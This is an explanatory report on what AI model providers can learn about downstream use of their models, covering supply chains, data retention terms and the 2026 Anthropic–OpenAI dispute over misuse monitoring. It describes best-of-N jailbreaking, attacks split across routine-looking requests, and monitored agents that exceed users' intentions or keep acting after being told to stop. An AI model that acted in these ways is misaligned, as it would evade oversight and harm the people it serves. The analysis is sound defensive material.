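# What foundation model providers can see and control about how their models are used downstream

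## How a model reaches a working system, and who sees what on the way

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains for general use and that others adapt to many tasks. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, describe foundation models as general-purpose technologies: they take a great deal of data and computing power to produce, and they can then power a wide variety of downstream applications. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are the best-known families. The company that builds such a model and offers it to others is its provider. (European Union law also uses "provider" for the maker of a finished AI system, which may be a different firm.)

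Much of the use happens inside products that other companies build and sell, and that the provider may never see. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, report from Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus that the company had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of the year, about 80% of it from enterprise customers who pay by usage. Some enterprise customers use a model internally, and others build it into software they sell.

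How much a provider can learn about where its models end up, and what it can do with that information, depends on the problem it is looking for. It may be looking for misuse, such as a customer who wants help with a cyberattack, or for dependence, where a legitimate system has come to rely on the model, perhaps without anyone having planned it. A provider could be good at detecting one and very bad at detecting the other.

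### What a request contains

Software sends requests to a hosted model and receives its answers through an application programming interface (API). A typical request specifies the model and includes a key that identifies the paying account. It also contains the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the user's words, any documents the software has attached and, often, the earlier part of the conversation. The answer may be plain text, or it may include a tool call, which is a structured request for software to carry out an action, such as running code or sending a payment.

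The prompts, files and outputs that pass through the API are customer content. Metadata is data about requests other than their content, such as the account, time, volume and model version. A provider that bills by use needs at least some metadata to write invoices, but it does not need to keep the content. Some customers have zero data retention terms, under which the provider, with stated exceptions, does not store content after answering a request.

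*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes this way of selling AI as a service, in which application developers submit inputs and receive outputs without necessarily having any insight into how the model works. The provider, in turn, may not know what the outputs are for, because the developer doesn't have to explain and the model can rank a list of patients equally well whether they are real or invented.

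### From provider to end user

Several organisations can stand between a model and the person it affects. An integrator builds the model into its own product or workflow, and a deployer, which may be the same company, puts the finished system into use. An intermediary, such as a cloud platform, a reseller or a router that passes requests to one of several models, may stand between the provider and the integrator. The end user may not know which model is involved. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of who can put things right when such a chain goes wrong, finds that people who use AI services often see little of what happens upstream.

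Real chains are seldom this simple. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats the supply chain as a network in which one organisation is upstream of another if it supplies inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. The paper's data include ByteDance, which reached OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence, and IBM, which rents OpenAI's models when a client's application needs a larger one. Even a full list of IBM's clients would not show which of them depend on OpenAI, or when.

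In an invented example, a hospital group buys triage software, which sorts emergency patients by urgency, from a vendor that serves forty such groups. The software runs on the hospital's servers. For each new patient, it uses the vendor's account to send a request to a cloud platform that offers the provider's model. The model's answer contains an urgency ranking and a tool call, and the software then moves the patient up the queue and pages a doctor. The vendor is the integrator, the hospital group is the deployer and the cloud platform is the intermediary.

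| Step | Hospital group | Vendor | Cloud platform | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parties sign contracts | Its contract with the vendor, which may not name the model | Contracts with forty hospital groups and with the platform | The vendor's name and billing details | Its agreement with the platform; the vendor's name, if the platform shares it |
| A nurse enters a case | The patient's record and the nurse's notes | The instructions it wrote for the model | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
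| The software sends a request and gets an answer | The full exchange, if it keeps logs | Request counts; the text only if the hospital shares it | The text as it passes through; account, time and volume | Anything from the full text to a usage total, depending on its terms with the platform |
| The software reorders the queue and pages a doctor | The action, and whether a nurse checked it | Error reports, if the hospital sends them | Nothing, unless a later request mentions the result | The same, at best |
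| Doctors treat the patient | The outcome | Whatever the hospital reports | Nothing | Nothing |

The provider's column has little in the table's top and bottom rows, which cover who relies on the model and what happens to them. The provider sees most in the middle rows, but even there the text may mislead, because several parties can write parts of it. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of system prompts, points out that each organisation in a chain can add instructions and can see only its own. Whoever runs the model handles the assembled text, but that text may not show whether the vendor or the hospital wrote a given line, or why.

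Neumann and Singh argue that typically each party sees only the part it manages, and no one observes all the components and their interactions. They illustrate this with a hypothetical mental-health chatbot that a company offers its staff. An employee writes of feeling overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate AI service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a suitable reply. The system ends up turning a moment of stress into a formal report. The supplier of the language model could inspect its own logs and find a sensible answer to the input the model received.

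### Four things a provider might know

People often treat four separate things as "knowing how a model is used": who the customer is, what the content is, what application it serves, and how much depends on it.

A provider can know who its customer is without knowing what the customer sends. If the triage vendor bought access directly, under zero data retention terms, the provider would have a company name, a billing address and an exact count of requests, but no stored prompts. Requests from all forty hospital groups would come through a single account in the vendor's name.

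The content of a prompt also doesn't establish which application it serves. A prompt that lists five patients with their symptoms and asks for a ranking by urgency might come from a live emergency department, or from a test that the vendor's engineers run every night on made-up cases. The two differ in use context, meaning the application a request serves and the decision or action that follows from the answer. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point about safety by comparing a knife as such with a knife on a playground. A prompt may contain clues to the use context, such as a hospital's name in the system prompt, but the integrator decides whether to include them.

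Even if the provider learns, perhaps from the vendor's website, that the software ranks real patients, it still doesn't know the criticality of the use, which is how much harm follows if the model fails, misbehaves or becomes unavailable. That depends partly on whether a nurse reviews every ranking and whether staff could go back to paper for a night. The hospital's rotas and habits determine both, and they change. If the hospital stops practising its paper procedure, the model becomes more critical, but the requests the provider receives stay the same.

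Spending is a poor substitute for this knowledge. A marketing agency that generates millions of product descriptions may send far more text than forty emergency departments. Contract length does not help much either. Herrera and Kahn report that much of Anthropic's revenue comes without long-term commitments, under contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. A customer with such a contract may still be unable to leave safely.

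The deployer is in a better position to judge. In June 2026, the US Department of War wrote that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models after a clash over military use (Fortune, 2026). The figure deserves some caution because the department was in open dispute with the company. But a department can at least count its own workflows and assess which ones matter. A supplier would see usage fall, but couldn't tell from that alone whether the remaining workflows were trivial or the hardest to move.

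A provider does not have to learn these things in a fixed order. A hospital executive who calls during an outage tells the provider a good deal about how critical the system is without sharing a prompt. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of what developers disclose, also looks directly at downstream use. Because of the risks of AI in high-risk domains, it includes indicators on the products that depend on a model and on its consumer, enterprise and government users. A list of dependent products would show much of the context in which a model is used, but not which products have a working fallback.

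The separation also explains why misuse and dependence require different evidence. A request for help making a nerve agent is alarming whoever sends it, but the triage prompt is harmless as text. A filter could correctly find nothing wrong with it, and the provider still wouldn't know that an emergency department was using the model.

### What the provider can do

A provider that learns something worrying can respond in several ways. It can bind customers by contract to a usage policy, which sets out what they may use its models for. It can block prompts or answers that break those rules. It can suspend an account, which stops everything that runs under it. It can also change or retire a model, which alters or ends the service for every product that relies on it.

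Anthropic combines contract and suspension in its terms for schools and teachers, which permit use for educational purposes only and let the company end a customer's access at its sole discretion if it believes there is misuse. Filtering is much more precise than suspension. It can stop one request, whereas suspending the triage vendor because of something one hospital did would also take the software away from the other thirty-nine groups, which the provider might not know exist.

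### Why anyone would want the total

When a model enters critical work through thousands of separate choices, nobody is responsible for the combined reliance on it. The hospital group chose a vendor and the vendor chose a model, and each choice may have been careful. But neither had any reason to ask how many other hospitals, ambulance services or pharmacies had come to use the same model by other routes, so a large part of a country's emergency care could end up depending on it without anybody deciding that this was safe.

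Bommasani and colleagues list single points of failure among the systemic risks of AI, which come from widespread deployment as well as from a model's capabilities. Both outages and flaws can spread. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI models inherit properties from earlier models and data, cites an initial version of Claude 4 that produced the same hallucinations as Claude 3 after its developers inadvertently trained it on Claude 3's hallucinated outputs. The study also notes that a system that calls a model in real time needs different monitoring from one that used a model once to produce a dataset. The triage software calls its model for every patient, so a newly introduced fault could reach all forty hospital groups the same day.

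A model's answers carry more risk when software acts on them. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that as AI systems take consequential actions with less human oversight, they could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that catastrophic harm from external use of its models is unlikely compared with harm from internal use, and somewhat likely to be mitigated. But that claim concerns misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developers did not intend. A model with no such aims can still fail or become unavailable, disrupting many systems at once.

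Contracts and regulation do not automatically bring together what each firm knows. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that knowledge of risks stays within individual members of the supply chain, most likely because of commercial confidentiality. A risk may also arise only when several firms' technologies interact, in which case no single firm could have passed on a warning. *No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on why AI accountability fails, adds that each boundary between organisations gives the parties another chance to shift blame to each other.

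Outsiders can partly reconstruct these supply chains from public documents. Cen and colleagues started from 36 model providers, collected more than 13,000 public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract the relationships in them. They found about 9,700 organisations. Counting supply relationships alone, 924 organisations lie within two steps downstream of Anthropic and 852 within two steps of OpenAI. US federal agencies and the US military are among the buyers furthest downstream in the supply of models. These counts can overstate how far a provider's models spread. If a provider supplies a software firm and the software firm supplies a bank, the bank's product may not contain the model. The counts can also be too low, because public documents omit private deals and coverage is densest around the large providers. They are likely to miss a contract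 between a triage vendor and a regional hospital group, for example.

The hospital sees one deployment and the vendor sees forty, but requests from every vendor that uses the hosted model go to machines run by the provider or by a platform that has an agreement with it. The provider is therefore better placed than any other party in the chain to aggregate these requests. However, they do not show whether the nurse checks the ranking.

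## Four views of what providers should know

People who accept that providers are well placed to aggregate requests disagree about whether they should. Anthropic has argued that a provider must keep its customers' traffic for a while and look through it. OpenAI and many regulated companies want the content to stay with the customer and software to do the checking. Google and the software industry's trade association hold that the organisation using a system is the one that can know its purpose. Critics of the industry suspect that providers could find out much more than they do and benefit from not doing so.

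### Keep the traffic and examine it

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models. Customers with zero data retention terms had to give them up to use those models, but the terms still applied to older models. Anthropic's help page, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, gives the reason: "Some attacks only become visible across multiple requests."

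The simplest example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards. A filter that checks each version separately and then discards it may turn up only a few odd requests. The pattern is obvious if the provider stores the whole series. Anthropic makes the same argument about espionage and data extortion, where an attacker can split the work into steps that each look like routine system administration.

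Vetting customers doesn't solve this, because the attacker may be using somebody else's account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions cases where attackers stole or misused enterprise customers' credentials. If the customer is a bank, the requests arrive under the bank's name and the bank pays for them. The only sign of trouble may be a change in how the account is used, which a provider can't notice without a record of earlier use.

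Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports that Anthropic, in a risk report, said it expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers" and to "pose real risks to our business success", particularly if competitors did not follow. It would be odd for Anthropic to impose such a rule on its best customers if it thought the rule useless, though companies do have reasons to publicize their own sacrifices.

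The published evidence supports monitoring in general better than it supports this particular rule. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. This shows that providers can find misuse when they look for it. But all but one of the cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the June rule doesn't cover. The exception involved the Fable or Mythos class and was illicit distillation, the unauthorised use of a model's outputs to train another model. The safeguards on the stronger models may have deterred attackers, or misuse of those models may have gone unnoticed. The rule had also been in force for less than three months of the period. A selection of notable cases can't distinguish between these explanations.

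### Leave the content with the customer

Regulated companies object to another company holding the monitoring records, but they mostly don't object to monitoring itself. They have long monitored their own staff for insider threats, and many want help doing the same for AI agents.

Anthropic's account of its talks with more than 100 customers gives their reasons. A company that lets a new vendor hold its data may have to notify all its own customers and update its contracts with them. Strict rules also govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports. If software flags a conversation containing such material, the reviewer has to be one of the company's own people, already trained and cleared for the work. Wells Fargo, which helped shape the system that came out of these talks, describes the division of labour it wanted: "We keep custody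 of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

OpenAI adopted much the same position on August 19, 2026. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that mandatory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and with their commitments to the people they serve. OpenAI also maintains that the public need not lose protection. Under its proposal, automated systems compare related interactions while the customer controls either the storage or the encryption keys. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, and its staff don't get to read the content even then. A customer that wants to appeal can choose to share more. (Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them.)

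Some customers are also protecting trade secrets. *As OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an anonymous adviser to businesses who says that many had an "almost allergic reaction" to Anthropic's rule. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has made a related complaint publicly, warning that companies pay for AI twice, "once with money" and again with the proprietary knowledge they must reveal to make it useful. OpenAI and Anthropic both state that they do not train on enterprise data without permission, but a provider might learn how a customer's business works without training on its files.

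The best argument for customer custody may be that customers can leave. Forlini describes companies that are considering open models they can run on their own equipment, where no provider would see anything. A strict retention rule could therefore let a provider see its less sensitive traffic in detail while driving the most sensitive work to models it can't monitor. The size of this effect is uncertain, because Forlini doesn't say how many companies have moved, and running an open model takes expertise and may mean accepting weaker performance.

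The weak point is the response to an alert. In Anthropic's customer-held system, flags go directly to the customer, whose staff handle them. That makes sense if a thief has stolen the customer's credentials, since the customer is the victim and wants to know. It makes much less sense if the customer is doing the harm. OpenAI's design deals with this by sending OpenAI a signal it can base enforcement on, but the company might then have to decide whether to cut off a business without reading what the business did.

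The two companies have moved closer since the summer. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's customer-held option entered public beta on November 24. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company's current list of affected models and policies, still lists retention for at least 30 days as the default, along with a temporary zero-retention arrangement for eligible customers. Both companies now accept that someone has to keep a record for a while, but they differ over who holds it by default and who is notified of an alert.

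### Let deployers and public authorities track use

A stored record of requests would still omit most of what matters about the triage software from the earlier example. The hospital decides whether a nurse checks each ranking, and it receives the complaint if a patient waits too long.

In *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for software companies, argues that model developers "generally lack information about how other companies deploy their AI tools" and that integrators usually lack direct insight into later use as well. BSA considers the deployer generally best positioned to know whether a use matches its intended purpose, how people oversee it and what real-world conditions affect it. It compares this with privacy law, which distinguishes the company that decides why and how to process personal data from a contractor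 that handles the data on its instructions, and gives each duties that fit what it can see and control.

Google took a similar position in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), submitted to the US government that March. It says that a model's original developer often has "little to no visibility or control" over how a deployer uses it, and that the actor with the most control over a step should be responsible for it. Even when a developer supplies the deployer directly, Google argues, the deployer will often be best placed to understand the risks and monitor the system. Google also wants regulation to focus on specific applications, noting that an autocorrect feature does not pose the same risks as a healthcare application in an emergency room.

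Both organisations have an interest in this conclusion. In the same passage, Google argues that developers should not bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users, a position that is easier to defend if developers can't see what those customers do. The conclusion may still be right, because a provider could not work out a hospital's night-time staffing from a list of symptoms, however hard it tried.

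More seriously, deployers may not know enough either. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that the regulated user is supposed to manage risks that other firms built into the system, and one of those firms may not realise that it has created a risk. A hospital can judge how badly it would cope without its triage software, but it can't easily tell whether last week's model update made the rankings worse for a rare condition, and it has no way to count the other hospitals that rely on the same model.

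Bommasani and colleagues suggest collecting usage data from the channels through which models reach their users. A site that hosts models for download can count downloads, and a company that runs models for others can count queries or users. These hosts could publish periodic reports on the adoption of foundation models throughout the economy. This approach is especially useful for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because their developers may be poorly equipped to track how the models are used. Bommasani and colleagues mention market surveillance by government agencies as another option, which the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has begun to explore. They also want developers themselves to disclose more.

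Counts from distribution channels would show which models are spreading and how fast, across several providers at once. They would be only a rough guide to how much people depend on a model, because a hospital network could download it once and run it at every site, while a thousand hobbyists could download it and never open it again. Query counts and spending measure volume, not how much harm a failure would do.

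Bommasani and colleagues separately propose an adverse event reporting system, through which developers and users would tell a public body about harms and other incidents. Aviation has several such systems, including a confidential one that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. If three hospitals reported that their triage software had failed on the same night, the public body could look for a common cause. But the reports would need to identify the underlying model, which the hospitals may not know, and they would arrive only after the failure had happened.

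### Providers gain from not asking

The critics suspect that a provider left to itself would learn only enough about how its model is used to bill customers and prevent scandals. A provider earns more as more companies build on its model. Detailed questions about each use could slow sales and irritate customers, and the answers might oblige the provider to act.

Some evidence fits this account. In *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024), the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, reviewed the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta six months after recommending stronger safeguards for products built on their models. It found that none of the six had made the changes. It argued that developers stood to make the most money from other companies' products, yet in those products "safety seems to be optional".

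OpenAI could easily have collected the user complaints in the think tank's example. Snapchat's My AI chatbot used an OpenAI model, and a user who received a harmful answer reported it to Snapchat. OpenAI did not require companies like Snapchat to forward such reports, and a company breaking OpenAI's rules would have had no incentive to volunteer them. If the contract had required forwarding, OpenAI would have learned something about how its model behaved in other firms' products without receiving any stored prompts.

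Microsoft, on the other hand, did ask customers about their use if they wanted to weaken or turn off abuse monitoring on its Azure OpenAI service. They had to apply, answer detailed questions about their organisation, its size and its industry, and fit one of seven narrow use cases. These were the rules in 2024 and may have changed, but they show that a large provider can make access depend on an explanation of the use. A provider has the most reason to ask when a customer wants this kind of exemption.

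Other critics focus on what companies publish. Guo, in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on AI companies' usage reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads a project that has pooled 24,521 conversations from consenting users to provide such a source. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports* says the debate about AI's harms is taking place "in a data vacuum". *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that major companies "lack incentives to be highly transparent".

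That is far from showing that providers deliberately avoid knowing how their models are used, and the Center for American Progress does not claim that they do. Outsiders can't tell a company that knows a lot about its customers but publishes nothing from one that never asked. Anthropic's retention rule also counts against a simple version of the deliberate-ignorance hypothesis, since the company chose to see more even though it expected to lose business as a result.

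There is also a more innocent explanation. The customers who objected to retention were asking providers to know less about them, and a provider that agrees may profit from its ignorance without having planned to. Looking at information that customers don't mind sharing would help separate the two explanations. If a bank is willing to tell its provider that a system is critical, but the provider has no form for recording this, confidentiality can't explain why the provider doesn't know.

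### Common ground, and the missing map

OpenAI and Anthropic agree that some misuse may be apparent only across several conversations, and their dispute began with this fact. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either conversation might be innocent, but together they might point to a cyberattack. This example supports Anthropic's case for retention equally well.

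There is less open disagreement about consequences than the arguments over responsibility suggest. Neither company claims its monitoring can show what happens after the model gives an answer. The public record has the same gap. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that reviewed how 13 organisations document the impact of their models, finds that the public has more information on AI usage than ever but still doesn't know how common harms or serious incidents are.

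The retention dispute is mainly about misuse, and it could be settled in either side's favor without showing providers which critical services depend on their models. Anthropic's customer-held system looks for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. OpenAI's system returns the type and severity of a suspected risk. The triage software should not trigger either system, no matter how many hospitals come to rely on it.

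Dependence can also grow without any event that a detector could flag. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that when harms build up through repeated decisions, the technology may be deeply embedded in an institution by the time the pattern is visible.

A useful map would name the organisations that rely on a model, describe what each system does and record what happens if it stops. It would also cover several providers, since two hospital systems that seem independent might use the same provider. The network that Cen and colleagues built from public documents gives a partial outline, but a supply link doesn't show whether the buyer could manage for a week without what it buys. Deployers hold much of that information about their own systems, and providers or a regulator could ask them for it.

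### Where the views part

Five questions of fact separate these positions, and the answers can differ for misuse and for dependence.

- Does traffic reveal use? The case for retention needs traffic to reveal attacks, which is a much lower bar than revealing that a ranking decides who sees a doctor first. If providers could reliably infer the second from the first kind of record, the argument that only deployers can know would lose much of its force. A fair test would compare a provider's guesses with what deployers know about their own systems.

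- Do intermediaries and customer hosting hide it? *Position is Power* uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limit on how far an organisation can see along its own supply chain. Hosting by the customer can move that limit very close to the provider. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) finds that developers of open-weight models have few ways to monitor use when others run the model. The more critical work moves there, the less any retention rule can achieve.

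- Can providers enforce their rules? Knowledge is worth more to a provider that can act on it. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) knew of no model creator that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms, even where there was clear evidence of misuse. A provider that hosts its own model can suspend an account without a judge, but suspension is a poor remedy when the problem is that a hospital depends on the account.

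- Does the law send information back? The European Union's AI Act makes model providers pass some information down the chain to the firms that build on their models. A provider's knowledge of dependence would improve much more if deployers had to report in the other direction, or if a public authority collected their reports and shared the totals.

- Do providers want to know? If they do, and only lack the means, better reporting channels and privacy-preserving tools should be enough. If ignorance pays, providers may leave those tools unused until a law or a large customer insists.

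## Data retention terms and safety monitoring

A provider can compare today's requests with last week's only if someone stored last week's. The data terms in a customer's contract determine who stores requests, for how long, and who may read them.

### The default and the exceptions

OpenAI's guide to its data controls describes two kinds of stored data, abuse monitoring logs and application state. The logs help the company enforce its usage policies. They may contain prompts, responses and metadata derived from them, such as the output of classifiers (programs that sort text into categories like "harmless" or "possible fraud"). Application state is whatever a feature has to store to work, such as a document that a customer uploads once and refers to for months.

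By default, OpenAI generates abuse monitoring logs for all use of its API and keeps them for up to 30 days. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if they are reasonably necessary to protect its services or others from harm.

A customer that wants OpenAI to keep less of its data must apply, meet additional requirements and get approval. It can then choose between two arrangements, for the whole organisation or for individual projects. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI leaves customer content out of the abuse monitoring logs, except for images and files in rare cases, and the customer can still use every feature, including those that store application state. Zero data retention (ZDR) keeps content out of the logs in the same way but also turns off some of that storage. For example, OpenAI ignores an instruction from a developer's software to save a response for later.

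Customers on either arrangement take on responsibility for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's policies. Some of them may have chosen it because of where their data would be stored, since OpenAI stores data outside the United States only for customers on special terms such as these. A European bank that mainly wants its data kept in Europe may therefore also reduce what OpenAI logs.

### What survives zero data retention

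*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a September 2026 guide from the consultancy Convective, describes zero data retention (ZDR) as several separate promises, each with its own conditions. Providers still keep quite a lot of data from customers who have ZDR.

The provider keeps metadata. In its rules on where it stores data, OpenAI classes account details, usage statistics, billing information and support requests as "system data", separate from customer content. System data also includes the structured output schema, a template in which a developer specifies the form of the model's answer. If the triage vendor's template had fields called "urgency rank" and "page doctor", those names would suggest what the software was for, even if OpenAI had kept none of the patients' symptoms.

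ZDR also limits what the provider stores, but not what its software reads as a request passes through. OpenAI's existing safety systems check each interaction of a ZDR customer individually. Anthropic applies its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to all traffic. These systems can therefore still block a ZDR customer's request for help with a nerve agent, but the provider cannot go back later and read that request alongside others.

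How much application state OpenAI stores depends on the endpoint, the address within the API that offers a particular function. Ordinary chat requests mostly leave no application state. Uploaded files, batch jobs, fine-tuning jobs and searchable document collections are not eligible for ZDR, and OpenAI may keep that data until the customer deletes it, even if the customer has ZDR for everything else. To speed up repeated prompts, OpenAI may also hold an encrypted, processed form of them on its machines for up to 24 hours. If the model uses another company's tool, that company's retention rules apply to whatever the tool receives.

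OpenAI scans images and files for possible child sexual abuse material when they arrive and keeps any suspect image for manual review, whatever retention terms the customer has.

OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring from a specific customer for a particular model, if it reasonably needs to do so to investigate or prevent severe risks. It calls this Safety Retention. It may then store the content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read it. The rest of the customer's traffic stays under the old terms. OpenAI must notify the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to honest businesses but also gives customers who are misusing the model advance warning.

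Zero data retention (ZDR) hides a good deal of what a provider might learn about misuse. It hides much less about customers' dependence on its models, and the paperwork may even help reveal it. Healthcare customers that want to send OpenAI patient data sign an addendum under US health privacy law. OpenAI learns from the addendum that a customer handles patient records, which a month of prompts might not have made clear, but not whether the customer's software sorts emergency patients or fills in insurance forms.

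### The dispute of 2026

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule of June 9, 2026 applied only to Claude Mythos 5, which was limited to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, a generally available version of the same underlying model with extra safeguards, particularly against cyber and biological misuse. According to Anthropic's help page, consumer accounts were unaffected because the company already kept their conversations. The rule did affect organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), but they could keep ZDR for older models by turning on retention only in a separate workspace, a part of an account with its own settings.

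The rule applies to what Anthropic calls Covered Models. These are models whose abilities, for example in software engineering or cybersecurity, are a substantial step up from earlier generations and would make misuse more dangerous. The label applies wherever a customer buys the model, including on other companies' cloud platforms.

Anthropic also restricted its own access to the stored conversations. By default, none of its staff could read them. If an automated system flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could look at it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

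That arrangement was fairly careful, but many customers in regulated industries didn't want Anthropic to hold the data at all. OpenAI offered them an alternative on August 19, when it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP). The system was for businesses only. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* notes that it excluded the consumer versions of ChatGPT, including the paid ones. PSP was hard to assess at first because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out, OpenAI had not yet published the technical details. OpenAI promised a white paper for September. According to Convective, the rollout began on September 22.

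Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1, thirteen days after OpenAI's preview. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, which it could hardly have done in thirteen days, so the work must have started before the preview. The consultations included every US bank that regulators class as systemically important to the world economy, and a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks.

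Observers disagreed about how far Anthropic had retreated. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described the company as backing away from its rule after pushback from enterprises. The Stack stressed that customers would still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor. Both are right, because Anthropic no longer insists on holding the data itself but still requires customers to keep it.

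Anthropic's bigger concession was to let eligible customers use the Fable models with plain ZDR until EFS was ready for them, so nobody had to keep a record that Anthropic's software could search. The arrangement is for customers' own internal business applications, though some products built on Claude may also offer it to their business customers, and Anthropic can withdraw it in response to misuse. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's warning about stolen credentials, since a thief can steal an eligible customer's credentials too. Either Anthropic judged the risk tolerable for a few months, or it was more worried about losing the customers.

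Anthropic had added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the Covered Models list by the time EFS entered public beta in late November, as Kovacs reported.

### One bank under both systems

Suppose a thief steals a bank programmer's credentials. On Monday the thief asks the model to explain some payment software, on Tuesday to look for flaws in it, and on Thursday to write a script that logs in to a server remotely. The bank's own programmers send requests like these every day.

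Under PSP, OpenAI's safety software first checks each request separately and probably finds nothing. The prompts and answers then go into storage, which a ZDR customer has to set up on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI's software examines related interactions together for patterns. OpenAI lists repeated attempts to get past safeguards, coordination between accounts, and attacks disguised as routine research. It also mentions the risk of an AI agent that keeps acting after a user has told it to stop.

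If the software connects Monday's conversation with Thursday's, the bank gets a full alert and OpenAI gets the alert's category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. The bank's security staff look up the conversations in their own storage and can send some of them to OpenAI if they want to explain or appeal.

OpenAI has a second version for data that it stores itself, called Private Retention with PSP (formerly "Eyes Off"). It keeps the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and the August announcement said that the customer would control the keys. OpenAI's staff are not allowed to review the content unless the law requires it. Customers don't necessarily choose this version, because OpenAI can notify a customer in writing that it can no longer use ZDR with a particular model. For at least some API functions, OpenAI may keep flagged content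 and only a sample of other requests. If the sample leaves out some of the requests that make up an attack, the software is less likely to recognise it.

Under EFS, the bank can store the prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the data has reached that storage. Automated software then scans a moving window of recent traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that exceed their users' intentions, such as one that exploits a software flaw to get into a database.

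When the software finds a possible threat, it creates a Safety Case. The bank's security staff can collect the case from their storage or load it into their existing security alert system. The case contains no prompts or responses, so staff have to look those up themselves. On Amazon's Bedrock service and Google-managed deployments, the cloud company operates the safeguards instead of Anthropic, and the data never leaves the cloud company's environment.

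Customers can choose the storage, the keys and fully automated review separately. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests that anyone who sends private data to an AI service should ask where the company stores it, how long it keeps it, and what it will do with it. The table below instead compares the terms by what the provider can find out. It assumes that the bank buys directly from the provider, uses only functions that store no application state, and takes all the privacy options in EFS.

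| Terms | Who holds the content | Who can read it | What the provider learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | The provider, for about 30 days, and the bank if it keeps logs | The provider's software, its staff in limited cases, and the bank | Potentially anything in the text, links between requests, and metadata |
| ZDR | The bank, if it keeps logs | The provider's software during each request, and the bank | Metadata and the results of checks on single requests |
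| PSP with the bank's own storage | The bank | OpenAI's monitoring software and the bank's staff | The same as under ZDR, plus the category and severity of alerts about patterns |
| EFS | The bank, in its own cloud account | Monitoring software that Anthropic or a cloud company runs, and the bank's staff | The same as under ZDR; alerts about patterns go to the bank |

By November, the two companies had more or less swapped positions. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, summarized their August positions in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026): Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. Under EFS, the customer both holds the case and receives the alert. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention Anthropic receiving a copy.

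### Software can still read the data

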